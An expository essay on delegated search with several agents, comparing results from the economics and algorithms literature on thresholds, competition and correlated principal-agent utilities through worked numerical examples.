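# Delegating to several agents whose utilities are correlated, and what recruiting more of them gains

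## How delegation to several agents works, and what can be correlated

In delegated search, a principal who cannot look for a solution herself asks one or more agents to do it. Each agent finds some candidate solutions and decides which to propose, and the principal chooses among the proposals. The agents have their own preferences, so the candidate an agent most wants her to adopt may not be the one she would have picked. In delegation without payments, she can influence what agents propose only through what she agrees to accept. A competition regulator, for example, can approve or block a proposed merger but cannot pay the companies to propose a better one.

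*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) illustrates the arrangement with a research grant. An agency announces a topic. Each investigator has several projects he could run on it, and a project's value to the agency may be quite different from its value to him. Each investigator sends in a proposal, the agency funds one, and the investigators who lose get nothing. *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2024) uses nearly the same example, in which a government committee has one project to fund and several research groups have interests that may differ from the nation's.

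Economists usually trace the theory to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis of the late 1970s and a 1984 paper. In his model, as Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) summarise it in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a single agent knows the state of the world and picks an action from a set that the principal permits, and she gives him more discretion the closer his preferences are to hers. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, studied a setting where the agent has a list of available projects that the principal cannot see, and asked which projects she should permit. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, used essentially the same model to ask how much she loses compared with searching for herself. They found that with one agent she loses at most half, if she sets her standard well. Hajiaghayi and colleagues then extended the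 work to several agents.

### The rules of the game

There are $n$ agents, and agent $i$ holds $k_i$ candidates. A candidate $\omega$ is worth $x(\omega)$ to the principal and $y_i(\omega)$ to agent $i$. Both values are nonnegative, and everyone gets zero if the principal adopts nothing. The number of candidates is fixed in advance, so an agent chooses what to propose but not how hard to search.

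The principal first commits to a rule. Each agent then looks at his own candidates and makes his proposal, and the principal applies the rule. She can adopt only a candidate that some agent has found. She learns the true $x$ of a proposal before she is bound by it, so an agent can hide a good candidate but cannot pass off a bad one as good. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption for grants by noting that the committee can have a panel of experts check a favoured proposal. The assumption is still strong, and it would fail wherever judging a solution is about as hard as finding one.

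An agent's gain depends on the type of payoff. Under a *winner-only payoff*, agent $i$ receives $y_i(\omega)$ if the principal adopts his own proposal $\omega$, and zero if she adopts anyone else's. This is the grant case, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume it, as do Bechtel and Dughmi. Under an *outcome payoff*, agent $i$ receives $y_i(\omega)$ if the principal adopts $\omega$, whoever proposed it. An investigator who mainly wants a disease cured is closer to having an outcome payoff, since he gains when a rival's better project wins.

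The *single-proposal rule* lets each agent propose at most one candidate. The principal announces a set of acceptable candidates beforehand and picks the proposal in that set with the highest $x$. She loses nothing by using this rule instead of asking for longer lists or several rounds of messages. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show this for one agent. Given any more elaborate procedure, the principal can accept exactly the candidates that could come out of it when the agent plays his best strategy. The agent then proposes the acceptable candidate he likes most, which is also the one he would have steered the elaborate procedure towards. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove the version for several agents, which says that for any rule and any equilibrium of it, some single-proposal rule leaves the principal at least as well off, whatever candidates the agents find.

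The simplest acceptable set is a *threshold*, the lowest $x$ at which the principal will accept a proposal. She needs to see only her own value to apply it. If she can also observe $y$, she can demand a higher $x$ from candidates that the agent likes a great deal. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in the working-paper version of their article, use mergers to explain why she might refuse a proposal with a positive value. A firm may have two possible mergers, where the more profitable one is worse for society overall but still better than no merger. If a regulator approves every merger that is better than none, the firm will propose the more profitable one. Under a stricter standard, it has to propose the other.

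For example, suppose an investigator has two projects: project A with $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.2$, and project B with $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.8$. If he is the only applicant and the agency accepts anything, he proposes B and the agency gets 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, he has to propose A and the agency gets 0.9. But if he had found only B, the agency would have got nothing with the same threshold.

The yardstick for all of this is the *first-best value*, which is what the principal would expect if she could see every candidate and take the best:

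$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i,\,j}\, x(\omega_{i,j})\Big],$$

where $\omega_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th candidate of agent $i$. Bechtel and Dughmi note that she would also get this much by delegating to agents whose interests were identical to hers. Some results bound the ratio between what she gets and the first-best value, others the difference, and the two can give quite different impressions when the first-best value is small.

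Since an agent's best proposal depends on what the others propose, outcomes have to be compared at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a stated amount by doing so. A game may have several equilibria, so it matters whether a guarantee covers all of them or only the one best for the principal. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove results of both kinds, while Bechtel and Dughmi measure the principal's loss at her best equilibrium. To handle ties, the analysis also assumes that an agent never proposes a candidate when he holds another that he or the principal would prefer and that neither of them would like less.

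Finally, agents are *symmetric* if they all have the same number of candidates, $k$, and draw them from the same distribution. An agency comes close to this when it shortlists investigators with similar publication records. Without some such condition, one agent's candidates might all be better than everyone else's, and the principal would in effect be delegating to him alone, however many others she invited. Bechtel and Dughmi use a weaker version, in which an agent's candidates may come from different distributions as long as every agent has the same collection of distributions.

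### What the agents know and what the principal knows

In the *complete information* setting, each agent sees the others' candidates before proposing. In the *incomplete information* setting, each agent knows only the distributions the others draw from.

In a variant of the earlier example, the investigator with projects A and B faces a rival with a single project instead of a threshold. With complete information, the investigator does just enough to win. If the rival's project is worth 0.5 to the agency, the investigator proposes B, which wins and gives him 0.8. If it is worth 0.7, B would lose, so he proposes A, which wins and gives him 0.2 and the agency 0.9.

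Now suppose he knows only that the value of the rival's project to the agency is uniform on $[0,1]$. Proposing B wins with probability 0.6 and gives him 0.8, an expected 0.48. Proposing A wins with probability 0.9 but gives him only 0.2, an expected 0.18, so he proposes B. When the rival's project turns out to be worth 0.7, the rival wins and the agency gets 0.7, although the investigator had a project worth 0.9 to it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of bidders in a first-price auction, who bid less than the object is worth to them and accept that they will sometimes lose it. Competition still affects the agent's choice here, but only through his beliefs about the rival's project.

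A rule is *Bayesian* if it uses the distributions from which the agents draw their $x$ values, and *prior-independent* if it does not. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense if the principal knows that projects above 0.7 are reasonably common. If she knows nothing about the distribution, any threshold she sets might be above every candidate's value, so a safe prior-independent rule accepts whatever is proposed and relies on competition between the agents to keep the proposals good. With one agent there is no competition, and Hajiaghayi and Shin remark that no prior-independent rule can then come within any fixed factor of the first-best value. To set a Bayesian threshold in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's single-agent model, the principal has to know how many candidates the agent has and how their $x$ values are distributed, but not what the agent wants.

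### Three correlations

So far nothing ties $x$ to $y$, one agent's tastes to another's, or one agent's findings to another's. "Correlated utilities" can refer to a correlation in any of these three pairs, and the three correlations are different quantities.

The *principal-agent correlation* concerns one candidate and the two parties to its adoption. For a candidate $\omega$ held by agent $i$, it is

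$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(x(\omega),\, y_i(\omega)\big).$$

At $+1$ the agent ranks his own candidates exactly as the principal does. At $-1$ his favourite is her least favourite.

The *agent-agent correlation* concerns one outcome and two agents who both have an opinion of it:

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(y_i(\omega),\, y_j(\omega)\big), \qquad i \neq j,$$

where $\omega$ ranges over everything that either of them might propose. (Where only the order of preference matters, a rank correlation does the same job.) The principal's values do not appear in it at all.

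The *candidate correlation* concerns two candidates, found by different agents, and one person's valuation of both:

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(x(\omega_i),\, x(\omega_j)\big), \qquad i \neq j,$$

where $\omega_i$ and $\omega_j$ are random candidates of agents $i$ and $j$. Here the randomness has to include the task as well as the agents' luck. Two investigators may work quite independently on any given topic, and their findings will still move together across topics, because some topics are easier than others. The same definition covers mistakes, if one replaces $x$ with an indicator that equals 1 when a candidate is wrong and 0 when it is right.

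Each of the three can be at its maximum while the other two are zero. In an example with two laboratories, fair coins determine everything, and values are either 0 or 1.

To illustrate the principal-agent correlation, suppose the laboratories work on different diseases. One coin flip per project determines its value, which is the same for the agency and the laboratory that found it. A separate flip determines the project's value to the other laboratory. The principal-agent correlation is then 1, but the laboratories' opinions of any given project are unrelated, and so are the values of different projects.

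To illustrate agent-agent correlation, suppose both laboratories want a new microscope and like exactly the projects that would justify buying one. Whether a project needs the microscope doesn't affect its value to the agency, and each project gets its own pair of coins. The laboratories agree about every project, so the agent-agent correlation is 1, but we can't infer what the agency would like from what they like, or one project's value from another's.

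In an example of candidate correlation, a single coin toss decides whether the whole field is ripe. If it is, every project is worth 1 to the agency, and otherwise every project is worth 0. A separate toss for each laboratory and project decides how much that laboratory likes that project. The candidate correlation is 1, and the other two correlations are 0.

The example with two diseases works only because each laboratory shares the agency's view of its *own* projects and not of its rival's. If both laboratories followed the agency's values across all projects, they could not help agreeing with each other. When two agents' utilities each have correlation $\rho$ with $x$ over the same set of outcomes, their correlation $r$ with one another must satisfy

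$$r \;\geq\; 2\rho^2 - 1,$$

because three correlations are possible together only if their matrix has no negative determinant, and here that condition reduces to $(1-r)(1+r-2\rho^2) \geq 0$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the agents' correlation with each other is at least 0.62. It can be zero only if $\rho$ is no higher than about 0.71. So agents who are well aligned with the principal across the board do come with an agent-agent correlation attached. The converse fails, as the microscope shows: agents can agree perfectly with one another about something the principal does not care about.

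Zero correlation is also weaker than independence. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $y = (x - \tfrac12)^2$, their correlation is zero, yet $x$ determines $y$. An agent with utility $y$ always prefers the candidate whose $x$ is furthest from $\tfrac12$. A theorem that requires independence need not hold for utilities that are merely uncorrelated.

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's one-agent model, "independent utilities" means that $x$ and $y$ are independent random variables for a randomly drawn candidate. Hajiaghayi and colleagues keep that requirement for each agent and add that different agents' draws are independent of one another. The assumption therefore sets the principal-agent correlation and the candidate correlation to zero, but places no condition on the agent-agent correlation. The two laboratories that both want a microscope satisfy it even though they agree about everything. Under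 a winner-only payoff, the missing condition doesn't affect the proofs, because an agent collects nothing from a rival's candidate. Under an outcome payoff, an agent's opinion of a rival's candidate affects what he proposes.

Bechtel and Dughmi assume only that different candidates are independent draws. The $x$ and $y$ of a single candidate can depend on each other in any way, so in their model the principal-agent correlation can take any value and the candidate correlation is zero.

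All three quantities appear in *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applies the delegation model to large language models that each propose an answer to the same reasoning problem. *ALIGN* calls independence "unrealistic" when principal and agents face a shared problem. It instead assumes a principal-agent correlation of zero or more, gives all agents the same internal utility function, and describes its analysis as accommodating correlated candidate answers. These are separate assumptions, and each needs its own justification.

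### Twelve candidates

We can isolate the effect of dividing the search among agents by holding the candidates fixed. Suppose there are twelve candidates, whose values to the principal are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. One agent may hold all twelve ($n = 1$, $k = 12$), or four symmetric agents may hold three each ($n = 4$, $k = 3$). The total stays at twelve because a new agent who brings new candidates helps the principal both by enlarging the pool and by competing with the existing agents. Zhu and colleagues also hold the total number of candidates equal when they compare one agent with several.

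Let $M$ be the largest of the twelve values. It is at most $t$ only if all twelve are, which has probability $t^{12}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \int_0^1 \big(1 - t^{12}\big)\,dt = 1 - \frac{1}{13} = \frac{12}{13} \approx 0.92.$$

This first-best value is the same for one agent and for four, because a principal who can see every candidate does not care who holds the best one. It also does not depend on the agents' tastes, so the principal-agent and agent-agent correlations affect only how much of the 0.92 she receives. The candidate correlation can change the first-best value itself. If all twelve candidates always had the same value, the best would be worth no more than any other, and the first-best value would fall to 0.5.

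## What more agents add whatever the correlation

Some guarantees hold regardless of how a candidate's value to the principal, $x$, depends on its value to the agent, $y$, so she can rely on them without knowing whether the agents share her tastes, oppose them or have unrelated ones. Most of these guarantees require the $x$ values of different candidates to be independent draws, and all assume winner-only payoffs.

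### One agent and a threshold

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee of half the first-best value has a short proof, which Bechtel and Dughmi give as part of a result for $n$ agents. Let $X^*$ be the value to the principal of the agent's best candidate. She sets the threshold $t$ so that $X^*$ has an even chance of reaching it. Her expected payoff then has two parts:

- With probability $\tfrac12$ the agent has something acceptable, and she gets at least $t$.
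- When $X^*$ is above $t$, there is at least an even chance that all the agent's other candidates are below $t$. He then has to propose the best one, which gives her an extra $X^* - t$.

Adding these gives

$$\tfrac12\, t + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[X^*] - t\big) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X^*].$$

This proof doesn't use the agent's utility. Whenever the agent has several acceptable candidates, the proof counts the principal's utility as no more than the threshold, so it holds even if he always picks the one she likes least.

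Kleinberg and Kleinberg found the guarantee through a connection to the *prophet inequality*, a result about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take or leave each. If he takes the first prize above a suitable fixed threshold, he can expect at least half the expected value of the largest prize. In delegation, the agent's preferences determine which acceptable candidate the principal gets, much as the order of arrival determines which acceptable prize the gambler gets.

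No rule can guarantee more than half of the first-best value. In an example adapted from Hajiaghayi and colleagues, an investigator has two projects. The safe project is always worth 1 to the agency and 10 to him. The risky project is worth 100 to the agency with probability 0.01 and about 0.01 otherwise, and 5 to him either way. The first-best value is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99$. If the agency accepts the safe project, he always proposes it and the agency gets 1. If it refuses the safe project, he proposes the risky one, which is worth 1.01 to the agency on average. As success becomes rarer and the prize larger, the ratio of the agency's best payoff to the first-best value approaches one half.

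The agency loses in this example because it has to decide whether to accept the safe project without knowing if the investigator has something better. He isn't hostile to the agency, and his value for each project is fixed before anyone knows how the risky one turns out. When all the candidates come from the same distribution, the guarantee rises to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as Hajiaghayi and Shin report from Kleinberg and Kleinberg's paper.

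For twelve uniform candidates, the principal can do much better than half. Suppose one agent holds all twelve and always proposes the acceptable candidate with the lowest $x$. With threshold $t$ she expects

$$t + \frac{1}{13} - t^{12} - \frac{t^{13}}{13},$$

which is largest near $t = 0.79$, where it equals 0.80. Without a threshold, the same agent would propose the worst of the twelve, worth $1/13$, or about 0.08.

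The one-half guarantee also extends to choosing several candidates at once. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation*, prove it for a single agent when the permitted sets form a *matroid*, meaning that any part of a permitted set is permitted and a smaller permitted set can always be enlarged with some element of a larger one. "At most three projects" and "at most one project per department" are both constraints of this kind. The best earlier guarantee for this problem was one quarter. The agent's utilities must be positive, but they can depend in any way on the principal's values and on each other.

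In this setting, the principal may need to restrict combinations of projects as well as their quality. In one of Abdi and colleagues' examples, she can adopt any two of three projects. Two are safe, worth 1 each to her and 2 each to the agent. The third is worth 1 to the agent, and to her it is worth 12 with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise. If she permits any pair, he proposes the two safe projects and she gets 2. If she permits at most one safe project, he adds the risky one whenever it succeeds, and she expects 4, compared with a first-best value of 4.75.

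### Splitting the same candidates among several agents

Suppose several agents share out the candidates that one agent used to hold, and the principal keeps the same acceptable set. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that this change can't leave her worse off. Let A be the single agent's proposal, which is his favourite acceptable candidate. After the split, some agent holds A and values it just as highly. If he proposes something else, he likes it no better than A, so it must be at least as good for the principal. Otherwise it would be worse than A for both of them, and the model rules out such proposals. The principal takes the best proposal, so she gets at least the value of A.

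For example, a requester on a crowdsourcing platform has $100, and each worker charges $10 per solution. She can buy ten solutions from one worker or two from each of five. If the workers are equally skilled and have similar tastes, five workers are at least as good for her as one.

But adding agents can also gain nothing. Suppose the investigator with the safe and the risky project has fifty rivals, and all their projects are worth less than 0.01 to the agency. Whatever he proposes beats everything they have, so the agency faces the same choice as before and still gets at most 1.01 out of 1.99. Hajiaghayi and colleagues call such an agent a *super-agent*. Because one may be present, no rule can guarantee more than one half, however many agents there are, unless we assume something about how similar they are.

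A super-agent does even more damage if the principal sets no threshold. Suppose the super-agent has one project worth 0.95 to the principal and another worth 0.05, he prefers the second, and every rival project is worth less than 0.05. A principal who accepts anything gets 0.05, because the super-agent can propose his worse project and still beat his rivals.

### When agents can see each other's candidates

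With complete information and no dominant agent, rivals do put pressure on the agent with the best candidate. Let $X_{(1)}$ be the highest value to the principal of any agent's best candidate, and $X_{(2)}$ the second highest. The principal accepts any proposal and picks the one with the highest $x$.

In every equilibrium, the principal gets at least $X_{(2)}$. If a proposal worth less than that won, the top agent and the runner-up would both have a candidate that could beat it, and at least one of them would be getting nothing. That agent would gain by proposing his best candidate, so this can't be an equilibrium. The argument requires only that agents prefer winning to losing. It works separately for each set of candidates the agents might find, so the candidates don't need to be independent.

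The principal must announce in advance how she will break ties. If she tossed a coin between equally good proposals, two agents might each propose a candidate that they like but that is poor for her, since each would still win half the time.

Her expected loss compared with the first-best value is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_{(1)} - X_{(2)}\big].$$

If the principal knows the distributions, she can add a threshold $\tau$. This guarantees her $\tau$ when only the top agent can reach it, but she gets nothing when no agent can.

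For symmetric agents and values between 0 and 1, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the expected gap is at most $(1 - 1/n)^{n-1}$. This bound is 0.5 for two agents and falls towards $1/e$, or about 0.37, as $n$ grows. The gap reaches the bound when each agent has a $1/n$ chance of holding a candidate worth 1 and all other candidates are worth nothing. Often only one agent then has a valuable candidate, and he faces no competition that would push him to propose it.

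Less extreme distributions give smaller losses. Let $V$ be the variance of a single agent's best candidate. If the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, as the uniform and exponential distributions do, the loss is at most $\sqrt{4V/3}$. If the density of $x$ never decreases, the loss is at most $\sqrt{12V}/(n+1)$, which shrinks as either the number of agents or the number of candidates per agent grows.

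For uniform values we can calculate the gap exactly. Each agent's best candidate is below $v$ with probability $v^k$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_{(1)} - X_{(2)}\big] = n\int_0^1 \big(v^{k(n-1)} - v^{kn}\big)\,dv = \frac{nk}{(nk-k+1)(nk+1)}.$$

With four agents and three candidates each, the gap is $12/130$, or about 0.09. The runner-up's best candidate is therefore worth about 0.83 on average, compared with a first-best value of 0.92. The general bound on the loss, $\sqrt{12V}/(n+1)$, is 0.13 here.

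In fact, the principal gets more than 0.83, because the winner has to use one of his own candidates and often has only one that beats the runner-up's best. He has a choice only if he holds both the best and the second-best of the twelve, which happens with probability $2/11$. Neighbouring values are $1/13$ apart on average. Even if he always proposes the worst candidate that would still win, she loses only

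$$\frac{1}{13}\left(\frac{2}{11} + \frac{2}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\right) = \frac{1}{65} \approx 0.015,$$

where the second term covers the case in which he holds the top three. She can therefore expect at least 0.91.

### The cost of examining proposals

So far we have assumed that examining proposals takes the principal no time. In practice, each extra agent adds a proposal to examine. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare one worker who finds ten solutions with five workers who find two each, where every worker proposes one solution. If a solution takes five minutes to find and $t$ minutes to examine, the single worker's search and the principal's examination take $50 + t$ minutes in total, while five workers searching in parallel bring the total to $10 + 5t$. Using five workers is faster only if the principal can examine a solution in less than ten minutes.

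The principal may be able to examine only $B$ of the $n$ proposals, where $B$ is at least 2. She then picks $B$ at random and adopts the best of them. With complete information and no threshold, her guarantee falls from the runner-up's best candidate to the best candidate of the agent ranked $n - B + 2$. This is because a proposal now has to beat only the $B - 1$ others she examines with it, so competition from the strongest rivals matters less.

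In the example with four agents, examining three proposals at random guarantees 0.71 and examining two guarantees 0.53. But if the principal had invited only two of these agents and examined both proposals, the runner-up's best candidate would have been worth 0.64. If she had invited three and examined all three proposals, it would have been worth 0.77. So on these guarantees, an agency that has time to read two proposals should shortlist two investigators rather than invite four and read two proposals at random. Hajiaghayi and colleagues say that random examination is not a clever choice, and suggest using what the principal knows about the agents to decide which proposals to read.

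The assumption that agents can't lie about $x$ can also fail when examination is costly. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe later work on a single agent who may misreport a candidate's value if he expects the principal not to inspect it. In that model, no rule guarantees the principal a fixed fraction of the first-best value.

### When agents know only the distributions

Bechtel and Dughmi study incomplete information with a threshold. Their agents can't collude and are symmetric in the weaker sense introduced earlier, with distributions of any form.

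The proof follows the one for a single agent. The principal chooses $t$ so that each agent has probability $p$ of finding nothing acceptable. Someone then has an acceptable candidate with probability $1 - p^n$, which gives her at least $t$. The agent with the best candidate of all has nothing else acceptable with probability at least $p$, and when that happens he has to propose it. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

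$$(1 - p^n)\,t + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^*] - t\big),$$

where $X^*$ is now the best candidate held by anyone. If she picks $p$ so that $1 - p^n = p$, this equals $p\,\mathbb{E}[X^*]$. With one agent $p$ is one half, as before. As $n$ grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the shortfall is of order $\ln n / n$.

They also show that no rule can guarantee a share above $1 - 1/(2n+1)$. In their example, each agent has two candidates. Each candidate is worth $1/\varepsilon$ to the principal with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and 1 otherwise. Exceptional candidates contribute about $2n$ to the first-best value, and ordinary ones add about 1 because usually nobody has an exceptional candidate. To get that 1, the principal must accept an ordinary candidate from some agent. But that agent can then propose the ordinary candidate even when his other one is exceptional, and she then loses about as much as she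 gained. So she gets about $2n$ out of $2n + 1$.

| Agents | Share the principal can secure | Share no rule can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

Nobody has closed the gap between the two columns. Bechtel and Dughmi tried setting different thresholds for different agents, but this did not improve the order of the guarantee.

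### Adversarial agents

Surprisingly, the agents in Bechtel and Dughmi's proof don't have to care about winning. Bechtel and Dughmi replace each agent with an *adversarial* one, who has no tastes and proposes whatever is worst for the principal, as long as it has some chance of winning. Without that condition, he would propose nothing. They then show that the guarantees are the same for adversarial agents as for self-interested ones.

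In every equilibrium, ordinary agents are no worse for the principal than adversarial ones. An ordinary agent gets nothing if he loses, so, like an adversarial agent, he proposes only candidates that have some chance of winning. An adversarial agent could have proposed the same candidate, and would have switched to one worse for the principal if he had one.

For the converse, they construct tastes that make an ordinary agent behave exactly like an adversarial one. Suppose there are finitely many possible values, $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_\ell$, and let $P$ be the probability that all the agent's rivals hold nothing better than $x_1$. Any proposal that can win at all will win in that case, so its chance of winning is between $P$ and 1. Now let the agent's utility from a candidate worth $x_j$ to the principal be

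$$y = (P/2)^j.$$

An agent who proposes a candidate one step better for the principal multiplies his chance of winning by at most $1/P$ and his utility from winning by $P/2$, so his expected payoff falls by at least half. He therefore proposes the acceptable candidate that is worst for the principal, whatever his rivals do.

Bechtel and Dughmi attribute the principal's gain from more agents to the larger pool of acceptable options those agents provide. They conclude that the gain is "not, in general, attributable to strategic competition". They repeated both claims in the short version, published at a 2025 conference on multi-agent systems.

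However, the tastes in this construction are extreme. Suppose four agents have three candidates each, and every candidate is equally likely to be ordinary or exceptional. An agent's three rivals have nine candidates, so the probability that all of them are ordinary is $P = (1/2)^9 = 1/512$, and he must value an exceptional candidate at $1/1024$ of an ordinary one. He would rather win with an ordinary candidate once in 512 attempts than with an exceptional one every time. The construction proves that competition can't improve a guarantee that must cover all possible tastes. Competition may still lead agents with milder tastes to propose better candidates.

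### Pool size or competition

Hajiaghayi and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the gain to "competitive tension" between the agents. The two papers mostly analyse different rules, so their explanations need not conflict. Hajiaghayi and colleagues emphasise results for a principal who accepts any proposal and agents who can see each other's candidates. With a single agent, this principal has no guarantee. With a second, she gets something at least as good as the runner-up's best candidate, but only because competition forces the top agent to beat it.

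Bechtel and Dughmi's principal knows the distributions and sets a threshold, and her agents can't see what their rivals have found. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also have a theorem for thresholds, and its proof makes no use of competition either. It counts only the threshold multiplied by the probability that someone reaches it. For uniform values this depends on the total number of candidates, $nk$, and not on how many agents hold them. With twelve candidates and a threshold of 0.81, the principal gets at least $0.81 \times 12/13$, or about 0.75. (The formula printed in the theorem gives a higher figure, but it doesn't follow from the threshold used in the proof.)

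The papers also measure success differently. Hajiaghayi and colleagues bound the absolute loss when the principal accepts anything, while Bechtel and Dughmi bound her share of the first-best value. The first-best value already includes every candidate the new agents bring, so if more agents only enlarged the pool, her payoff and the first-best value would both rise, but there would be no reason for her share to approach 1.

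In Bechtel and Dughmi's *shuffled* model, each candidate in a pool is assigned to an agent at random. The guaranteed share, the same $p$ as before, rises from one half with a single agent to nearly 1 with many. The pool stays the same as agents are added, and the agents are adversarial, so neither a larger pool nor competition can explain the increase.

Recruiting more agents helps the principal because each agent then holds a smaller share of the candidates. An agent can hide a good candidate only if he has another acceptable one to propose instead. With many agents, the principal can set a threshold high enough that each agent rarely has two acceptable candidates, but low enough that at least one agent almost always has one. A single agent with the same pool would often have several acceptable candidates at any threshold low enough that he almost always had one.

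The twelve uniform candidates make it possible to compare these effects with the pool held fixed. Suppose four adversarial agents with three candidates each face a common threshold $t$. Each proposes the lowest of his acceptable candidates and the principal takes the best proposal, so she expects

$$t\,(1 - t^{12}) + \int_t^1 \Big[1 - \big(1 + t^3 - u^3\big)^4\Big]\,du.$$

This is largest at a threshold of about 0.71, where it equals 0.88.

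| Who holds the twelve candidates | Threshold | Least the principal can expect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 0.08 |
| One agent | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Four agents who know only the distributions | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Four agents who see each other's candidates | None | 0.91 |
| First-best value | | 0.92 |

The increase from 0.80 to 0.88 comes entirely from dividing the candidates, since the pool is the same and no agent responds to his rivals. The principal can expect slightly more from the four agents in the next row, even though they face no threshold. Competition replaces it, which helps a principal who doesn't know the distributions and so can't set a threshold. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) credit Bechtel and Dughmi with a stronger guarantee under weaker conditions, but still attribute the principal's benefit in their own model to competition. Each description is accurate for the rules it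 refers to. But competition can reliably replace the threshold only if agents can see what they have to beat. When they can't, even symmetric agents may all propose their worst candidates.

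## Independent and opposed utilities

Suppose the principal knows nothing about the distributions, and the agents know only the distributions their rivals draw from. She accepts any proposal and relies on competition among the agents, who each have to guess how strong that competition will be. Her payoff then depends on how the agents' utilities relate to hers.

### The agent's trade-off

A candidate that the principal likes wins more often, while a candidate that the agent likes pays him more if it wins. Suppose that $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and that each of an agent's $n-1$ rivals proposes the candidate that is best for the principal. A proposal worth $x$ then wins only if all $k(n-1)$ rival candidates are worth less, so the agent proposes whichever candidate maximises

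$$x^{k(n-1)} \cdot y.$$

The exponent is the number of candidates the agent's rivals hold. As it grows, the agent gives more weight to the principal's value and less to his own.

The investigator with project A ($x = 0.9$, $y = 0.2$) and project B ($x = 0.6$, $y = 0.8$) proposed B against a single rival with a single project. He switches to A once his rivals hold at least four projects between them. Against three rivals with three projects each, his expected utility is 0.077 if he proposes A and 0.008 if he proposes B.

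But this calculation assumes that his rivals propose their best projects. If each of the three proposes the project that is worst for the agency, B wins 82% of the time and gives him an expected 0.66. A wins almost every time but gives him only 0.20, so he proposes B. His choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so the same game can have several equilibria.

Bidders in first-price auctions bid less than their values, which economists call *bid shading*, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues see the same effect here. With $n$ bidders whose values are uniform, each bids $(n-1)/n$ of his value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. A bidder shades because he would regret a high bid if a lower one would have won. Similarly, an agent who proposes the principal's favourite gives up some of his own utility, and he regrets it if his rivals have nothing good to propose.

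Delegation is harder to analyse than an auction because an agent can choose only among the candidates he has found, whereas a bidder can bid any amount. The usual method of calculating equilibrium bids therefore doesn't work for delegation. Hajiaghayi and colleagues instead construct a bad equilibrium for opposed utilities and an approximate equilibrium for independent ones.

### Opposed utilities

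Utilities are *opposed* when an agent ranks his candidates in the reverse of the principal's order. If every agent proposes his favourite, each proposal is the candidate of his that the principal likes least, and the principal gets the best of these proposals.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that this can be an equilibrium even when the agents are symmetric. When $x$ is uniform, the principal's loss compared with the first-best value is then at least

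$$\frac{k-1}{k+1} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2k+3}},$$

and no prior-independent rule can rule out such a loss. The first term comes from comparing an agent's best candidate, worth $k/(k+1)$ on average, with his worst, worth $1/(k+1)$. The second allows for the principal taking the best of $n$ proposals.

With four agents, this bound is 0.11 when each has three candidates, 0.57 with ten and 0.90 with a hundred. The exact losses are larger, at 0.46, 0.79 and 0.98. So the principal does worse when her agents search more, because each is more likely to find something that he likes and she doesn't.

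To build the equilibrium, let $W(x)$ be the probability that a proposal worth $x$ wins when every rival proposes his worst candidate for the principal. For uniform values,

$$W(x) = \big(1 - (1-x)^k\big)^{n-1}.$$

Let each agent's utility be $y = 1/W(x)^2$. (The printed formula has a misplaced bracket; this is the version the proof uses.) An agent's expected payoff from a proposal is $W(x) \cdot y = 1/W(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. So if his rivals propose their worst candidates, he wants to do the same.

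These tastes are extreme. With four agents and three candidates each, an agent values a candidate worth 0.1 to the principal over a thousand times as much as one worth 0.5. His utility also has to grow without limit as $x$ approaches zero, because a candidate worth almost nothing to the principal almost never wins, and he will propose it only if winning with it would be worth an enormous amount to him. The average of $y$ is infinite, so the ordinary correlation between $x$ and $y$ is undefined, although their rank correlation is $-1$.

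This equilibrium disappears when the agents' tastes are milder. Suppose $y = 1 - x$, which is also perfectly opposed to the principal's utility, and suppose an agent holds candidates worth 0.1 and 0.5 to the principal. If his three rivals propose their worst candidates, his expected payoff is 0.02 from the first and 0.33 from the second, so he proposes the second, even though he would rather win with the first. If his rivals propose their best candidates, his expected payoff from a candidate worth $x$ is $x^9(1-x)$, which rises until $x = 0.9$, so he proposes his best candidate whenever it is worth no more than 0.9. The harm from opposed utilities therefore depends on how steeply an agent's utility falls as the principal's rises, which a correlation coefficient doesn't capture.

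The example with extreme tastes also has a second equilibrium. If all the rivals propose their best candidates, an agent's expected payoff from a proposal worth $x$ is

$$\frac{x^{k(n-1)}}{W(x)^2} = \left(\frac{x^{k-2}}{\big(1 + (1-x) + \dots + (1-x)^{k-1}\big)^2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

This rises with $x$ whenever $k$ is at least 2, because the numerator doesn't fall and the denominator shrinks. Each agent then wants to propose his best candidate too, and the principal gets the first-best value. The same agents can therefore give her either 0.47 or 0.92 in the running example, depending on what they expect each other to do.

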